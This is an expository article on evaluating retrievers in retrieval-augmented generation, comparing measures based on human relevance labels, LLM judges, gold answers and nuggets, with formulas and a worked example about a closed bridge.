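# Evaluating Retrieval With and Without Reference Answers

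## What a retrieval measure needs to know

Information retrieval is the task of finding the documents in a collection that help with a given question. The retriever is the part of a system that does this, taking the question and returning a short list of passages, usually ranked. For most of the field's history, a person read that list. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the list goes to a language model, which writes an answer from the passages. In the notation of *Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023), the system retrieves a context c(q) for a question q and then generates an answer a(q) from it. The paper gives two reasons for building systems this way. A language model cannot answer questions about events after its training, and even the largest models struggle to memorise facts that rarely appear in their training text.

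Some measures compare the passages a retriever returns with material prepared in advance, such as a record of which passages are relevant or an approved answer. Others use only the question and the returned passages. This difference affects what a score can show, especially about passages the retriever missed.

### Why the retriever gets its own score

A RAG system can fail because the retriever missed the passage with the needed fact, or because the language model had the passage and misread it. *RAG-TESTER* (2026) points out that a tester who checks only the final answer may never learn where the failure began. *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts* (Brabant, 2026) explains that a separate retriever score helps a team decide where to put its effort, because it lets the team estimate what share of the failures the retriever causes.

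*AuditKIT* (2026) gives a small example in which retrieval scores change while answer scores do not, and the reverse. It uses six questions from HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset that supplies ten candidate paragraphs per question, two of which hold the supporting facts. Two keyword-based retrievers, BM25 and TF-IDF, each passed their top three paragraphs to the same small language model. BM25 found 75% of the supporting paragraphs and TF-IDF found 58%, but the model matched the reference answer on a third of the questions with either retriever. When the experimenters put the question before the paragraphs in the prompt instead of after them, answer scores changed, but retrieval scores did not because the paragraphs were the same. Six questions are far too few to show which retriever is better, and *AuditKIT* offers them only as an illustration.

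Samuel, Yates and colleagues (2026) observe in *CoverageBench* that if the retriever fails to surface a fact, the generator has no opportunity to include it. The model might still remember the fact from its training, but then no retrieved passage supports it. Retrieving good passages does not guarantee a good answer, however. In *Assessing the Downstream Utility of Evidence-Aware Retrieval in RAG*, Ghosh (2026) studied retrieval scores based on whether passages contain evidence for an answer, using five retrieval benchmarks and one full RAG task. The scores did not robustly predict answer quality on unseen topics. A retriever score is useful for diagnosing the retriever but should not replace a score of the answer.

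### Precision and recall

Most retrieval measures build on two fractions. Baeza-Yates and Ribeiro-Neto, in *Retrieval Evaluation*, write R for the set of relevant documents and A for the set that the system returned:

Precision = |R ∩ A| / |A|

Recall = |R ∩ A| / |R|

The vertical bars denote the number of members in a set, and R ∩ A contains the documents that are both relevant and returned. Precision is the share of returned documents that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant documents that were returned. In the *AuditKIT* case, BM25 returned 18 paragraphs over the six questions, and 9 of them were among the 12 supporting paragraphs. Its precision was 9/18 = 0.5 and its recall was 9/12 = 0.75.

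Precision and recall both ignore the order of results. Because retrievers return ranked lists, evaluators compute these fractions over the top k results, as Stanford NLP's *Evaluation of ranked retrieval results* describes, and call them precision@k and recall@k. Other measures give higher scores when relevant passages appear earlier in the list. A common one is nDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain), which gives a relevant passage less credit the lower it ranks, then divides the total by the total for the best possible ordering.

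Precision and recall have the same numerator and differ only in their denominators. Anyone with the retrieved list can count |A|, the denominator of precision. Computing recall requires |R|, which includes relevant documents that the retriever never returned, so someone has to find out how many of those there are.

### Labels, gold answers and nuggets

Researchers traditionally establish R by labelling passages. A relevance label, also called a judgment or qrel, records a decision, by a person or a model, on how relevant one passage is to one question. Some labels are yes or no, and others are graded. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Campos et al., 2024) describes the four grades used in the 2024 RAG track of TREC, a long-running series of retrieval evaluations organised by the US standards agency NIST. A passage gets a 0 if it has nothing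 to do with the question, a 1 if it seems related but contains no part of an answer, a 2 if it has at least a partial answer, which may be unclear or buried in other material, and a 3 if it is dedicated to the question and answers it at least in part. A fixed set of documents, questions and labels is called a test collection, and it lets researchers compare retrievers under the same conditions.

Assessors could label every document for every question in tiny collections, such as the early Cranfield collection, but not in large ones. According to Stanford NLP's *Assessing relevance*, the standard substitute is pooling, in which assessors label only the merged top k results of several systems, called the pool. In the 2024 RAG track, the pools drew on the top 20 passages from each of 77 submitted runs. For the 27 questions that NIST's assessors labelled entirely by hand, Upadhyay and colleagues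 report an average pool of 332 passages, out of a collection of about 113.5 million. In practice, R therefore means only the relevant passages that at least one system found.

Labels can also mark spans of text within a document, in which case the evaluator has to decide what counts as finding a span. Brabant's test set has 96 questions about a telecommunications business, with reference spans of 1 to 202 words. When recall counted a span as found if the retriever returned any part of the same document, it had almost no correlation with human grades of the final answers (r = 0.05, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one). The correlation rose to 0.35 when recall instead counted the words of the span that appeared in the retrieved text.

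A gold answer is a correct response that someone wrote or approved in advance. It does not show where in the collection the evidence is. To evaluate a retriever with a gold answer, an evaluator checks whether the retrieved passages support its claims.

A nugget is a smaller unit, either one fact or one question with its answer, that a complete answer should contain. Voorhees's 2003 definition, quoted in *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2024), also requires that an assessor be able to decide, yes or no, whether a response contains the nugget. In the method that *The Great Nugget Recall* (2025) describes, assessors list the nuggets and mark each one "vital" if a good response must have it, or "okay" if it is welcome but not necessary. A person or a language model then checks each response against the list.

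With nuggets, recall is the share of facts found, which can differ a good deal from the share of passages found. A retriever may return ten highly relevant documents that all cover the same aspect of a question. Samuel and colleagues write that high recall of relevant documents is enough to ensure coverage of the information but not necessary, because several documents may contain the same fact and only one of them is needed.

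An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to assign labels or scores. It can do the assessor's work at any of these stages, including labelling passages, for which *UMBRELA* (Upadhyay, Pradeep and Thakur, 2024) introduces an open-source tool. The choice of a person or a model as judge does not determine whether the measure needs a reference, because a person can assess a list without a gold answer and an LLM can check passages against one that a person wrote.

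### Agreement on labels and agreement on rankings

When researchers compare one way of scoring with another, they usually report one of two statistics.

Cohen's kappa concerns labels. Two judges who both call most passages relevant will often agree by luck, and kappa corrects for that:

kappa = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

Here P(A) is the share of items on which the judges agreed, and P(E) is the share on which they would agree by chance. Stanford NLP's textbook gives an example with 400 documents. Both judges say yes to 300 and both say no to 70, so P(A) = 370/400 = 0.925. One judge says yes 320 times and the other 310 times, so P(E) = (320/400 × 310/400) + (80/400 × 90/400) = 0.665. Kappa is (0.925 − 0.665) / (1 − 0.665) = 0.776. The textbook averages the two judges' rates before computing P(E), while Cohen's version keeps them separate, but the result here is the same to three decimals.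 By the textbook's rule of thumb, a kappa above 0.8 is good, 0.67 to 0.8 is fair, and anything lower is a dubious basis for an evaluation. Human relevance judges usually have a kappa in the fair range.

Kendall's tau concerns the order in which two measures rank the same systems. Take every pair of systems and count the pairs that both measures put in the same order (C) and the pairs that they put in opposite orders (D). For n systems without ties:

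tau = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

In *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection*, Nelson, Bhathena and colleagues (2026) ranked 11 retrieval systems on a set of financial questions, once with published human labels and once with labels from an LLM judge. The two nDCG@10 rankings agreed on the order of 49 of the 55 pairs of systems and disagreed on 6, so tau = (49 − 6)/55 = 0.78.

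Labellers can disagree on many labels and still produce similar system rankings. Nelson and colleagues also had a second LLM relabel 18,870 passages from a biomedical collection. The two models disagreed on 27% of the items, but their labels put 89% of the system pairs in the same order by nDCG@10. Labelling errors that affect all systems about equally change the scores but not the order. A team can tolerate such errors when choosing between retrievers, but not when it needs to know whether recall is 0.6 or 0.8.

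### Sorting measures by their inputs

The measures that need the least information use the question and the retrieved passages. In Es and colleagues' version of context relevance, an LLM extracts the sentences that could help answer the question, and the score is their share of all the sentences retrieved. A judge can also assess sufficiency, meaning whether the passages together contain enough to answer the question. The retrieval judge in *The RAT* (2026) receives the question and the documents and outputs a yes or a no. To measure question-derived coverage, a judge breaks the question into parts and counts how many of them the passages answer. DeepEval, a software library, labels its *Contextual Relevancy* metric "Referenceless". The metric also requires the system's generated answer, but nobody has to prepare that in advance.

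Other measures also need a gold answer or a list of nuggets to check the passages against. The last group, which includes precision, recall and nDCG as test collections use them, needs labelled passages. Once the labels exist, a program can calculate the scores without a judge by matching the identifiers of the returned passages against those of the labelled ones.

| Inputs | Examples | Preparation for each question |
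|---|---|---|
| Question and retrieved passages | Context relevance, sufficiency, question-derived coverage | None |
| Question, retrieved passages, and a gold answer or nuggets | Recall of the gold answer's claims, coverage of nuggets | Write or approve an answer, or list its facts |
| Question, retrieved passages, and labelled passages | Precision, recall and nDCG on a test collection | Label passages, usually from a pool |

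In the strict sense, a reference-free measure belongs in the top row because it uses only the question and what the system returned. The measures in the other rows are reference-based. Published usage is looser. For example, *Deepchecks* (2026) describes reference-free metrics as those that need no predefined gold answers, which would include a measure built on thousands of labelled passages. The name Ragas is also confusing. Es and colleagues introduced it in 2023 as a reference-free framework, but the software library of that name now also offers context recall, which, according to Ragas' *Context Recall*, "always requires a reference to compare against".

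The looseness can mislead a reader about what a result supports. Brabant found that DeepEval's contextual precision had a correlation above 0.5 with word-level recall, and correctly noted that it did so without using reference spans. But DeepEval's *Contextual Precision* requires an expected answer and is labelled "Reference-based", because the LLM judges each passage's relevance by checking it against that answer. The correlation is therefore evidence for judging passages with an expected answer, and does not show how well a judge does with the question alone.

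### What the judge reads and what the measure uses

A judge can need much less information than the measure that uses its labels. In Nelson and colleagues' procedure, the judge (GPT-4.1) receives one question and one passage at a time and returns a grade from 0 to 2. The prompt contains no gold answer or other passages, so the judge assigns each label without a reference. The passages come from a pool of the top 100 results of all 11 systems. Precision@k for one system requires only the labels on its top k results, but recall@k also requires the number of relevant passages in the whole pool, including those that only other systems found.

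Suppose a system's top ten contains four passages that the judge labels relevant, and the pool contains eight relevant passages in total. Precision is 4/10 = 0.4 and recall is 4/8 = 0.5. Then another retriever is added to the comparison and finds two relevant passages that no earlier system had found. The original system's list and labels are unchanged, so its precision is still 0.4, but its recall drops to 4/10 = 0.4 because the pool now contains ten relevant passages.

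This does not change how systems rank on any single question, since every system's recall shrinks by the same factor. It can change the ranking when recall is averaged over many questions, although in tests by Nelson and colleagues, only systems with nearly identical nDCG@10 scores changed places as the pool grew. A lenient judge can also lower recall, because counting more documents as relevant increases the denominator. The LLM in their tests judged relevance more broadly than the human labels did, and recall was 17% to 39% lower, depending on the dataset.

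Pooled labels can thus reveal that a system missed a passage, provided that another system found it. A list of nuggets may also depend on other systems' work, even though a grader needs only the list and the text to be graded. *The Great Nugget Recall* recounts that when NIST first used the method in 2003, assessors wrote the nuggets from documents they had already judged relevant, which had been pooled from many systems' searches.

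### An example: the old bridge

Later sections score one invented example in several ways. A user asks: why was the old bridge closed, and what replaced it? The gold answer contains four facts:

- F1: the cause was corrosion.
- F2: the bridge closed in 2020.
- F3: a ferry served as an interim replacement.
- F4: a new bridge opened in 2024.

The collection holds ten passages. Five are irrelevant to the question, and the five relevant ones are these:

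| Passage | What it reports | Facts from the gold answer |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | Corrosion | F1 |
| P2 | Corrosion and the closure in 2020 | F1, F2 |
| P3 | The interim ferry | F3 |
| P4 | The new bridge of 2024 | F4 |
| P5 | A ship strike, a second cause of the closure | None |

P5 is relevant because it answers part of the question, but whoever wrote the gold answer left the ship strike out.

Two retrievers each return five passages. List A consists of P1, P2, P5 and two irrelevant passages. List B is the same except that it has P4 instead of P1. Neither list includes P3, the passage about the ferry.

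## The case for relevance labels made by people

### From Cranfield to TREC

Test collections date from the 1960s, when Cyril Cleverdon ran indexing experiments at Cranfield in England. In *Philosophy of IR Evaluation*, Voorhees explains why researchers use them instead of only asking users how satisfied they are. A laboratory test costs less, and because the experimenter controls the conditions, it shows more clearly which change to a system affected the results. Voorhees acknowledges that it is also an abstraction from real searching.

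Soboroff (2024) writes in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* that the Cranfield method assumes every document has a label for every query. It also assumes that a document is relevant if it is on the topic, that its relevance does not depend on any other document, and that the labels represent what users in general would decide.

*Evaluating the performance of information retrieval systems using test collections* credits TREC, which began in the early 1990s, with popularising the method. An assessor thinks up an information need and writes a long description of it, which TREC calls a topic. Participating groups submit ranked lists for the topic, and the same assessor then labels the pooled results.

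*Retrieval Evaluation with Incomplete Information* (Buckley and Voorhees, 2004) reports that the average TREC collection has 50 topics and about 800,000 documents, with pools of 1,000 to 2,000 documents per topic. For each topic, an assessor therefore read at most about 0.25% of the collection. The usual measures count all unread documents as irrelevant.

### Scoring a ranked list

Recall@k needs a yes-or-no label for each document, so an evaluator with graded labels has to choose which grades count as relevant. The 2021 TREC Deep Learning track, which tested passage retrieval for web-style questions, counted grades 2 and 3 as relevant and 0 and 1 as irrelevant (Faggioli, Dietz and colleagues, 2023, *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment*).

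nDCG uses the grades directly. If g_i is the grade of the result at rank i, then:

DCG@k = sum over i from 1 to k of g_i / log2(i + 1)

nDCG@k = DCG@k / (DCG@k of the best possible ordering)

Because of the logarithm, a passage at rank 1 gets its full grade, one at rank 3 gets half, and one at rank 5 gets about 39%.

In the bridge example, five of the ten passages are relevant. List A returns P1, P2 and P5, and List B returns P2, P4 and P5, so each has a recall@5 of 3/5 = 0.60. If nobody had labelled P5, the evaluator would count four relevant passages and credit each list with two, so both scores would fall to 2/4 = 0.50.

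Recall is the same for A and B with either set of labels, although B is more useful. B includes the passage about the new bridge, which answers the second half of the question, while A has two passages about corrosion and nothing on what replaced the old bridge. The two lists also have the same nDCG if P1 and P4 have the same grade and appear at the same rank. nDCG does depend on the order of the passages. With yes-or-no labels, either list scores 0.72 if its three relevant passages come first and 0.45 if they come last.

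The tie follows from the Cranfield assumption that each document's relevance is independent of the others. An assessor who reads P1 alone should label it relevant, but that label cannot show that P2 already covers the same fact.

### Why the labels should come from people

Soboroff, of NIST, argues that judging relevance and retrieving documents are the same problem. A retriever predicts which documents are relevant, and so does an assessor, who is in effect predicting which documents would belong in a hypothetical report. Evaluation means treating one set of predictions as the truth and scoring the other against it. If a model were good enough to supply the truth, Soboroff reasons, developers would use that model as the retriever.

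Soboroff concludes from this that measured performance has a ceiling. Standard measures give their highest score to a ranking that places every document labelled relevant above all others, so a system can at best match the labels. If a system finds a relevant document that the labels omit or wrongly mark as irrelevant, that document counts as a mistake, and the better system scores lower than a perfect copy of the labels would.

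Soboroff accepts that human labels also limit the performance an evaluation can measure, and regards claims of superhuman performance against them as measurement error. But the field has aimed to build systems that understand documents as well as people do, so a human limit at least matches that aim. When a language model writes the labels, the limit is that model's performance. A later, better model would disagree with the labels wherever it had improved, and would score lower as a result.

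The proof does not fully support the recommendation in Soboroff's title. It shows that no system can score above the labels, but not that the labels will rank two ordinary retrievers incorrectly. A judge that makes far fewer mistakes than either retriever can still rank them correctly. The argument is strongest when the retrievers are about as good as the judge. Soboroff expects this to be common because developers build the same language models into their systems.

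Faggioli and colleagues consider the reply that a judge can be a larger and slower model than any search engine could practically run, and can have information that the retriever lacks, such as a list of facts that a good passage should contain. But they note that a developer can use such a model to reorder just a few top results, and that if software can collect the extra facts for the judge, a retriever could collect them too. Soboroff allows one exception on similar grounds. A model trained on people's labels for the topics in the test can usefully score the competing systems because it has information they lack.

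In *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, Clarke and Dietz (2024) argue that because retrieval systems exist to serve human needs, only a person carrying out an information task can determine whether a passage is useful for it. They regard a model's grade as a score from another ranking method, even if the prompt reads like the instructions for a human assessor. Close agreement between the model's grades and human labels might then show only that the model is a good ranker. They also warn that evaluation can become circular, because developers can build the judge into the systems it scores.

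This argument supports some human labels better than others. In the TREC procedure above, the person who labels the documents also invented the information need, so they have some authority over what would meet it. The Deep Learning tracks draw on MS MARCO, a collection built from real queries to the Bing search engine. A hired assessor there has to guess from a few words what a stranger wanted, much as a model does. The assessor may still guess better, but the claim that only people can guess well needs evidence about how good the guesses are.

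Faggioli and ten colleagues, who disagreed among themselves, set out the case for each side. In favour of models, they point out that a model does not get bored or let the previous document influence its view of the next one, and that it can work in languages for which assessors are hard to find. Against models, they argue that "LLMs are not people" and that nobody knows whether their labels differ systematically from users' judgments. In their example, a page that recommends lemons as a cure for cancer is on topic for someone who asks whether lemons cure cancer, but a trained assessor may recognise that it is wrong and reject it. The researchers are unsure whether a model would do the same. Most of the eleven favour a compromise in which models assist human assessors.

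### What the labels cost

According to Soboroff, a typical TREC track occupies about six assessors for two to four weeks, and NIST must also train and monitor them and write the software they use. Faggioli and colleagues report that the pools for the 50 topics in the main task of TREC-8, held in 1999, contained more than 86,000 documents, and that labelling them took over 700 hours and cost about $15,000. This is roughly 30 seconds and 17 cents per document.

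Relevance labels made by models are much cheaper than those made by people. In February 2023, Faggioli and colleagues relabelled the 10,828 passages of the 2021 Deep Learning track with GPT-3.5 for $111.90, or about a cent each. They cite a human labelling task of similar size, with untrained assessors, that cost 25 cents per label.

A research community can share the cost of building a TREC collection and use the collection for years, but a company testing a retriever on its own documents has to pay for its own labels. It may have to pay again when the documents change.

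### Passages that nobody labelled

The main objection to human labels is that there are never enough of them. Buttcher, Clarke and colleagues, in *Reliable Information Retrieval Evaluation With Incomplete and Biased Judgements*, call pooling inherently biased against systems that did not contribute to the pool. In the bridge example, replacing P5 in list A with P3, the ferry passage, gives a second list that ties with A at 0.60 under full labels. If the pool missed P5, A would drop to 0.50 and the second list would rise to 3/4 = 0.75, although neither list has changed.

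The harm is greatest for new kinds of retriever. Older systems such as BM25 match the words of the query, so pools built from them contain documents that share those words. Dense retrievers turn queries and documents into vectors and can match a passage that shares none of the query's words. Upadhyay (2026), in *LLM-Based Frameworks for Information Retrieval Evaluation*, observes that assessors may never see such passages, which then get a default grade of zero. A dense retriever can therefore score lower because it finds relevant passages that word matching misses.

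Some collections have far fewer labels than TREC's. MS MARCO typically has one passage labelled relevant per query, so the evaluation counts almost every other relevant passage as irrelevant, which makes it a false negative. The 2019 and 2020 Deep Learning tracks used MS MARCO passages but had assessors label many more of them. Gienapp, Potthast and colleagues (2025), in *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs*, found more than 50 relevant passages for each of 29 topics from 2019 and 28 from 2020.

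MacAvaney and Soldaini (2023), in *One-Shot Labeling for Automatic Relevance Estimation*, measured how sparse relevance labels affect comparisons of systems. For each query in three Deep Learning tracks, they kept only the first relevant passage in a BM25 ranking and treated all others as irrelevant. They then ranked the submitted systems by precision@10 and compared that ranking with the one from the full labels. Kendall's tau between the two was −0.03 for 2019, 0.43 for 2020 and 0.39 for 2021. For 2019, the sparse labels gave no useful information about which systems were better.

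### A measure that skips the gaps

Buckley and Voorhees designed a measure called bpref that ignores unlabelled documents. It counts how often a system places a document labelled irrelevant above one labelled relevant:

bpref = (1/R) × sum over relevant r of (1 − |n ranked higher than r| / R)

Here R is the number of documents labelled relevant, r is one of them, and n is any of the first R documents labelled irrelevant that the system returned. In the usual implementation, a relevant document that the system missed adds nothing to the sum.

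Suppose that P5 has no label and that List A is as follows: an irrelevant passage, P1, P5, P2, another irrelevant passage. R is 4. One passage labelled irrelevant ranks above P1 and P2, so each contributes 1 − 1/4 = 0.75, and bpref is (0.75 + 0.75)/4 = 0.375. Moving P5 to the top would not change bpref, but it would lower nDCG by pushing P1 down. However, finding P5 does not raise bpref. If P5 were labelled relevant, the score would be 0.48.

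Buckley and Voorhees tested the measure on submissions to three TREC tracks, randomly deleting more and more of the labels. They used a variant, bpref-10, that replaces R with R + 10 inside the sum, because the original is too coarse when a topic has only one or two relevant documents. They regarded two rankings of systems as equivalent if tau was above 0.9. Tau for bpref-10 stayed above 0.9 until only half the labels remained on the noisiest collection, and until only a quarter remained on TREC-8. Its rankings were generally more stable than those from the standard measures, although precision@10 did slightly better on the noisiest collection once 40% or fewer of the labels were left.

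Random deletion is an easier test than the missing labels found in practice, because it affects all systems alike. Buckley and Voorhees acknowledge that a good new kind of system might return documents for different reasons than the systems that formed the pool, and that they had not shown bpref to be fair to such a system. Researchers have not widely adopted measures like bpref, and MacAvaney and Soldaini note that no TREC track in 2021 used one as an official measure. Some papers instead report the share of top results that have labels, which at least lets readers see when a score depends on guesses about unlabelled documents.

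### When assessors disagree

Even where labels exist, another person might have assigned different ones. Harter (1996), in *Variations in relevance assessments and the measurement of retrieval effectiveness*, complained that researchers had long known this but had hardly studied how it affected their results. Faggioli and colleagues cite one comparison of two sets of human labels in which kappa was 0.52, well below the range described as fair in the Stanford textbook.

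In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, Voorhees (2000) tested whether the disagreements mattered by comparing how the same TREC systems ranked when NIST scored them with different sets of relevance labels. The labels differed substantially, but the rankings were very similar. Faggioli and colleagues quote a tau of 0.90 from this work for mean average precision, a measure that averages the precision at the rank of each relevant document. This is the best evidence that human labels can support comparisons between systems despite being subjective.

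Soboroff was surprised by these results and wondered how much worse the labels could get. In a 2001 experiment with Charles Nicholas and Patrick Cahan, he replaced the assessors' labels with random picks from the pool, and the best systems then looked like the worst. Javed Aslam and Robert Savell later explained that, under random labels, much of a system's credit comes from documents that many systems return, so the experiment had measured popularity. In TREC-8, an average of 11 systems returned each relevant document, compared with 3 for each irrelevant one. The best systems scored poorly because they found documents that the others had missed.

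Disagreements between individual assessors, by contrast, seem to affect all systems about equally. Gaps in a pool often affect systems unequally, since they fall mostly on systems that did not contribute to it. A model's labeling errors may also affect systems unequally, depending on the model and the systems. Even if the model's labels agree closely with human labels on average, its errors could still bias the score of a particular new retriever.

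### Filling the gaps with a model

One way to keep human labels and reduce the gaps is to have a model label only the passages that people did not reach. Upadhyay, Kamalloo and Lin (2024), in *LLMs Can Patch Up Missing Relevance Judgments in Evaluation*, tried this on the Deep Learning tracks of 2019 to 2021. They deleted between 10% and 90% of the labels with grades 1 to 3, then asked a language model to replace them. The prompt described the four grades and showed two labelled examples of each. With the repaired labels, they ranked the submitted systems by nDCG@10 and compared the order with the original. These are the values of tau with 90% of those labels gone:

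| Track | Gaps filled by GPT-3.5 Turbo | Gaps filled by Vicuña-7B | Gaps counted as irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.927 | 0.862 | 0.624 |
| 2020 | 0.934 | 0.893 | 0.720 |
| 2021 | 0.923 | 0.871 | 0.508 |

Even Vicuña-7B, a small open model, did far better than the usual practice of assuming that unlabelled passages are irrelevant. But the design favours the models, because every deleted label had a grade of at least 1. The experiment therefore could not test whether a model wrongly judges irrelevant passages relevant, and most unlabelled passages in a real collection are irrelevant. Upadhyay's 2026 thesis extends the tests to five Deep Learning collections and again finds a substantial improvement over counting unlabelled passages as irrelevant.

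MacAvaney and Soldaini gave their models only the query and one passage known to be relevant. The models estimated how relevant the other passages were by comparing them with that one. The best method for ranking systems, a prompted Flan-T5 model, raised tau for precision@10 to between 0.87 and 0.91 on the three tracks. The individual labels were much less reliable. The best F1 score, which combines precision and recall in finding the relevant passages, was only about 0.6, and the models missed many of the less obvious relevant passages. MacAvaney and Soldaini therefore advise against using these labels to estimate recall.

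Gienapp and colleagues use Soboroff's exception. For each topic, they trained a separate small classifier on the assessor's labels to imitate that person's idea of relevance. They compared this approach with five prompted language models on the 2020 track. Every method kept 256 human labels per topic and supplied the rest. They measured agreement with the human ranking using Spearman's rho, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1, calculated for each topic and then averaged. For nDCG@50, the classifier trained on 256 labels reached 0.97, the language models reached 0.79 to 0.87, and counting documents with missing labels as irrelevant gave 0.49.

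For nDCG@10, the classifier led the best language model by 0.89 to 0.85, but this difference was not statistically significant. Its advantage lies further down the list, where the language models accepted many passages that the assessors had rejected. The classifier also offers some protection against circularity, because it works for only one topic and is a poor general retriever. Someone must label a hundred or more passages by hand before it can be used on a new topic.

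In both kinds of gap filling, the experimenters take the human labels as correct. When a filled-in label differs from the one they hid, they count the difference as the model's error.

### When the model reads more carefully than the assessor

In *Why Large Language Models can Secretly Outperform Embedding Similarity in Information Retrieval*, Benescu and de Jong (2026) had GPT-5.1 grade passages from the 2019 Deep Learning track on the 0 to 3 scale. With its reasoning mode on, the model gave the top grade to 94 passages that the assessors had labelled irrelevant. Benescu and de Jong read all 94 and concluded that the assessors had been wrong about 89 of them.

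Some of their examples are convincing. One query was about the difference between McDonald's McDouble and its double cheeseburger. An assessor gave a 0 to a passage explaining that the difference is one slice of cheese instead of two. Another query was whether Charles de Gaulle airport is in the main part of Paris, and the rejected passage gives its location as 25 km north-east of the city. Benescu and de Jong think that assessors, like retrievers that compare vectors, tend to overlook passages that answer a query without resembling it.

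Other examples are doubtful. For a query about the life cycle of the flea, the printed excerpt of the passage describes adults laying eggs in moist soil but does not name the insect. For "example of monotonic function", the two researchers accept a passage about a share of the vote that grew "monotonically" from one election to the next, although the person who typed the query probably wanted mathematics. They also knew which label came from the model, and they checked only the most extreme disagreements in one direction. The figure of 89 out of 94 is therefore evidence that the collection contains real errors, but weak evidence of how often GPT-5.1 is right when it disagrees with an assessor.

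Leniency could explain part of the result. The model's average grade was 1.23 with reasoning and 1.03 without, compared with 0.79 for the assessors. In *NormasTCU* (2026), which introduces a retrieval dataset in Brazilian Portuguese, every model tested gave fewer "irrelevant" labels than any of the human annotators. But *It Takes Two to Probe, Thousands to Retrieve* (2026) tested OpenAI's o3 on matching images with captions, and on one dataset the model rejected a third of the pairs that an expert had accepted. That study describes o3 as close to an additional annotator but not interchangeable with one, and uses the human labels as the ground truth.

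One argument for keeping human labels as the standard follows from Clarke and Dietz's position. Reading a passage carefully is different from knowing whether it is useful to someone, and a model that notices more connections may also accept passages that no user would want. Another argument is that even the case against the 2019 labels depends on human judgment, since two people read the 94 passages and decided which labels were right.

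The other answer starts from Soboroff's own theorem. If the assessors made mistakes, a retriever that avoids them loses points, so its score won't show the improvement. Benescu and de Jong suspect that this happened in their ranking test, where the best language models did no better than vector-based retrievers. They argue that faulty labels may have hidden the language models' advantage. Faggioli and colleagues had already written in 2023 that human labels could not reveal a model that surpassed human assessors.

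The second answer is right about first-pass labels, some of which assessors made at two a minute. A reader can check the passage for an airport's distance from Paris, and a label that contradicts the text should change no matter who spots the error. The first answer is stronger where relevance depends on the purpose behind the query, as in the monotonic function example. In those cases, a disagreement between model and assessor is a reason to ask a person again, ideally the one who asked the question.

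Some proposals use both people and models. Soboroff suggests having a model check an assessor's work for possible mistakes. Benescu and de Jong want to show trained annotators the old labels, the model's labels and the model's reasoning, and have them decide which label is right. Soboroff warns that people tend to trust a computer's advice more than they should, so it would be safer for annotators to decide first without knowing which label came from the model.

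## Recall against a gold answer or a list of facts

In the bridge example, lists A and B have the same recall when it is computed from relevance labels, although B is more useful. Measures that check the passages against a gold answer or a list of nuggets can distinguish the two lists.

### From matching strings to checking claims

For questions with short answers, the simplest method is a program that searches the retrieved passages for the text of the gold answer. It counts the question as a success if any of the top k passages contains that text. The method uses no judge, so the result is the same on every run.

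String matching can accept irrelevant passages and reject relevant ones. If the question is when the old bridge closed and the gold answer is "2020", a passage about the city's 2020 budget counts as a success. A passage that gives rust as the cause counts as a failure when the gold answer is "corrosion". The method is also of little use for longer answers, because a gold answer with four facts will rarely appear word for word in a passage.

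Context recall, in the Ragas library, replaces the string search with an LLM. The model breaks the gold answer into claims and decides whether the retrieved passages support each one:

Context recall = (claims in the gold answer that the passages support) / (all claims in the gold answer)

List A supports two of the four facts about the bridge, F1 and F2, and scores 2/4 = 0.50. List B supports F1, F2 and F4 and scores 3/4 = 0.75. P5 doesn't raise either score because the gold answer omits the ship strike.

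The Ragas documentation treats the gold answer as a substitute for a list of the passages the retriever should have found, because such a list takes much longer to prepare. The library also offers two variants that need the list and compare passages by their text or identifiers. These variants measure ordinary passage recall, although they share a name with the metric that uses the gold answer.

Ru, Qiu and colleagues (2024) use almost the same formula in *RAGChecker* and call it claim recall. They object to recall@k because it depends on labelled chunks (the pieces a system cuts its documents into), which ties it to one way of cutting them. If a developer doubles the chunk length, the old labels no longer match the passages, but the gold answer still applies.

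RAGChecker applies the same two steps, extracting claims and checking them against a text, to the system's own answer, so a developer can follow each fact through the system. Suppose the language model receives list B and writes an answer that mentions corrosion and the new bridge but not the year of the closure. The retriever missed F3, while the language model received F2 but left it out. Claim recall is 3/4. Ru and colleagues call the share of retrieved gold claims that reached the answer context utilization, which here is 2/3.

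RAGChecker measures precision as the share of retrieved chunks that support at least one gold claim. By this measure P5 is irrelevant, and both lists have a precision of 2/5 = 0.40, compared with 3/5 = 0.60 under relevance labels. When the gold answer omits the information a useful passage provides, the passage therefore earns no credit and also counts as noise.

### Nuggets, repetition and rank

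Context recall and claim recall weight every claim equally, so the year of the closure counts as much as its cause. Marking nuggets as vital or okay separates them by importance. If assessors mark F1 and F4 as vital because they answer the two halves of the question, list A scores 1/2 on vital nuggets and list B scores 2/2. The strictest version of this score counts only the vital nuggets that a text fully supports. *Decompose, Estimate, Select* (Tu, Kurumthottam and Suel, 2026) applies it to generated answers.

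The pyramid method, which came from research on summarisation, provides a finer scale. As Samuel and colleagues describe it in *CoverageBench*, several assessors list the facts an ideal summary should contain, and each fact's weight is the number of assessors who listed it.

If someone also records which documents contain which nuggets, a program can score any ranking of those documents without a judge. Let N be the set of nuggets for a question and N(d) the nuggets in document d. Subtopic recall is the share of nuggets that appear anywhere in the top k:

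Subtopic recall@k = |N(d_1) ∪ N(d_2) ∪ ... ∪ N(d_k)| / |N|

For the bridge lists, the scores are again 0.50 and 0.75. A second passage about corrosion does not change them, and neither does the order of the passages.

Alpha-nDCG takes account of both repetition and order. The gain from the document at rank r is:

gain(r) = sum over nuggets i in that document of (1 − alpha)^c(i)

Here c(i) is the number of higher-ranked documents that also contain nugget i. With alpha at 0.5, the first document containing a nugget gets a gain of 1 for it, the second gets 0.5 and the third gets 0.25. The score is then calculated as in ordinary nDCG, with this gain in place of the relevance grade.

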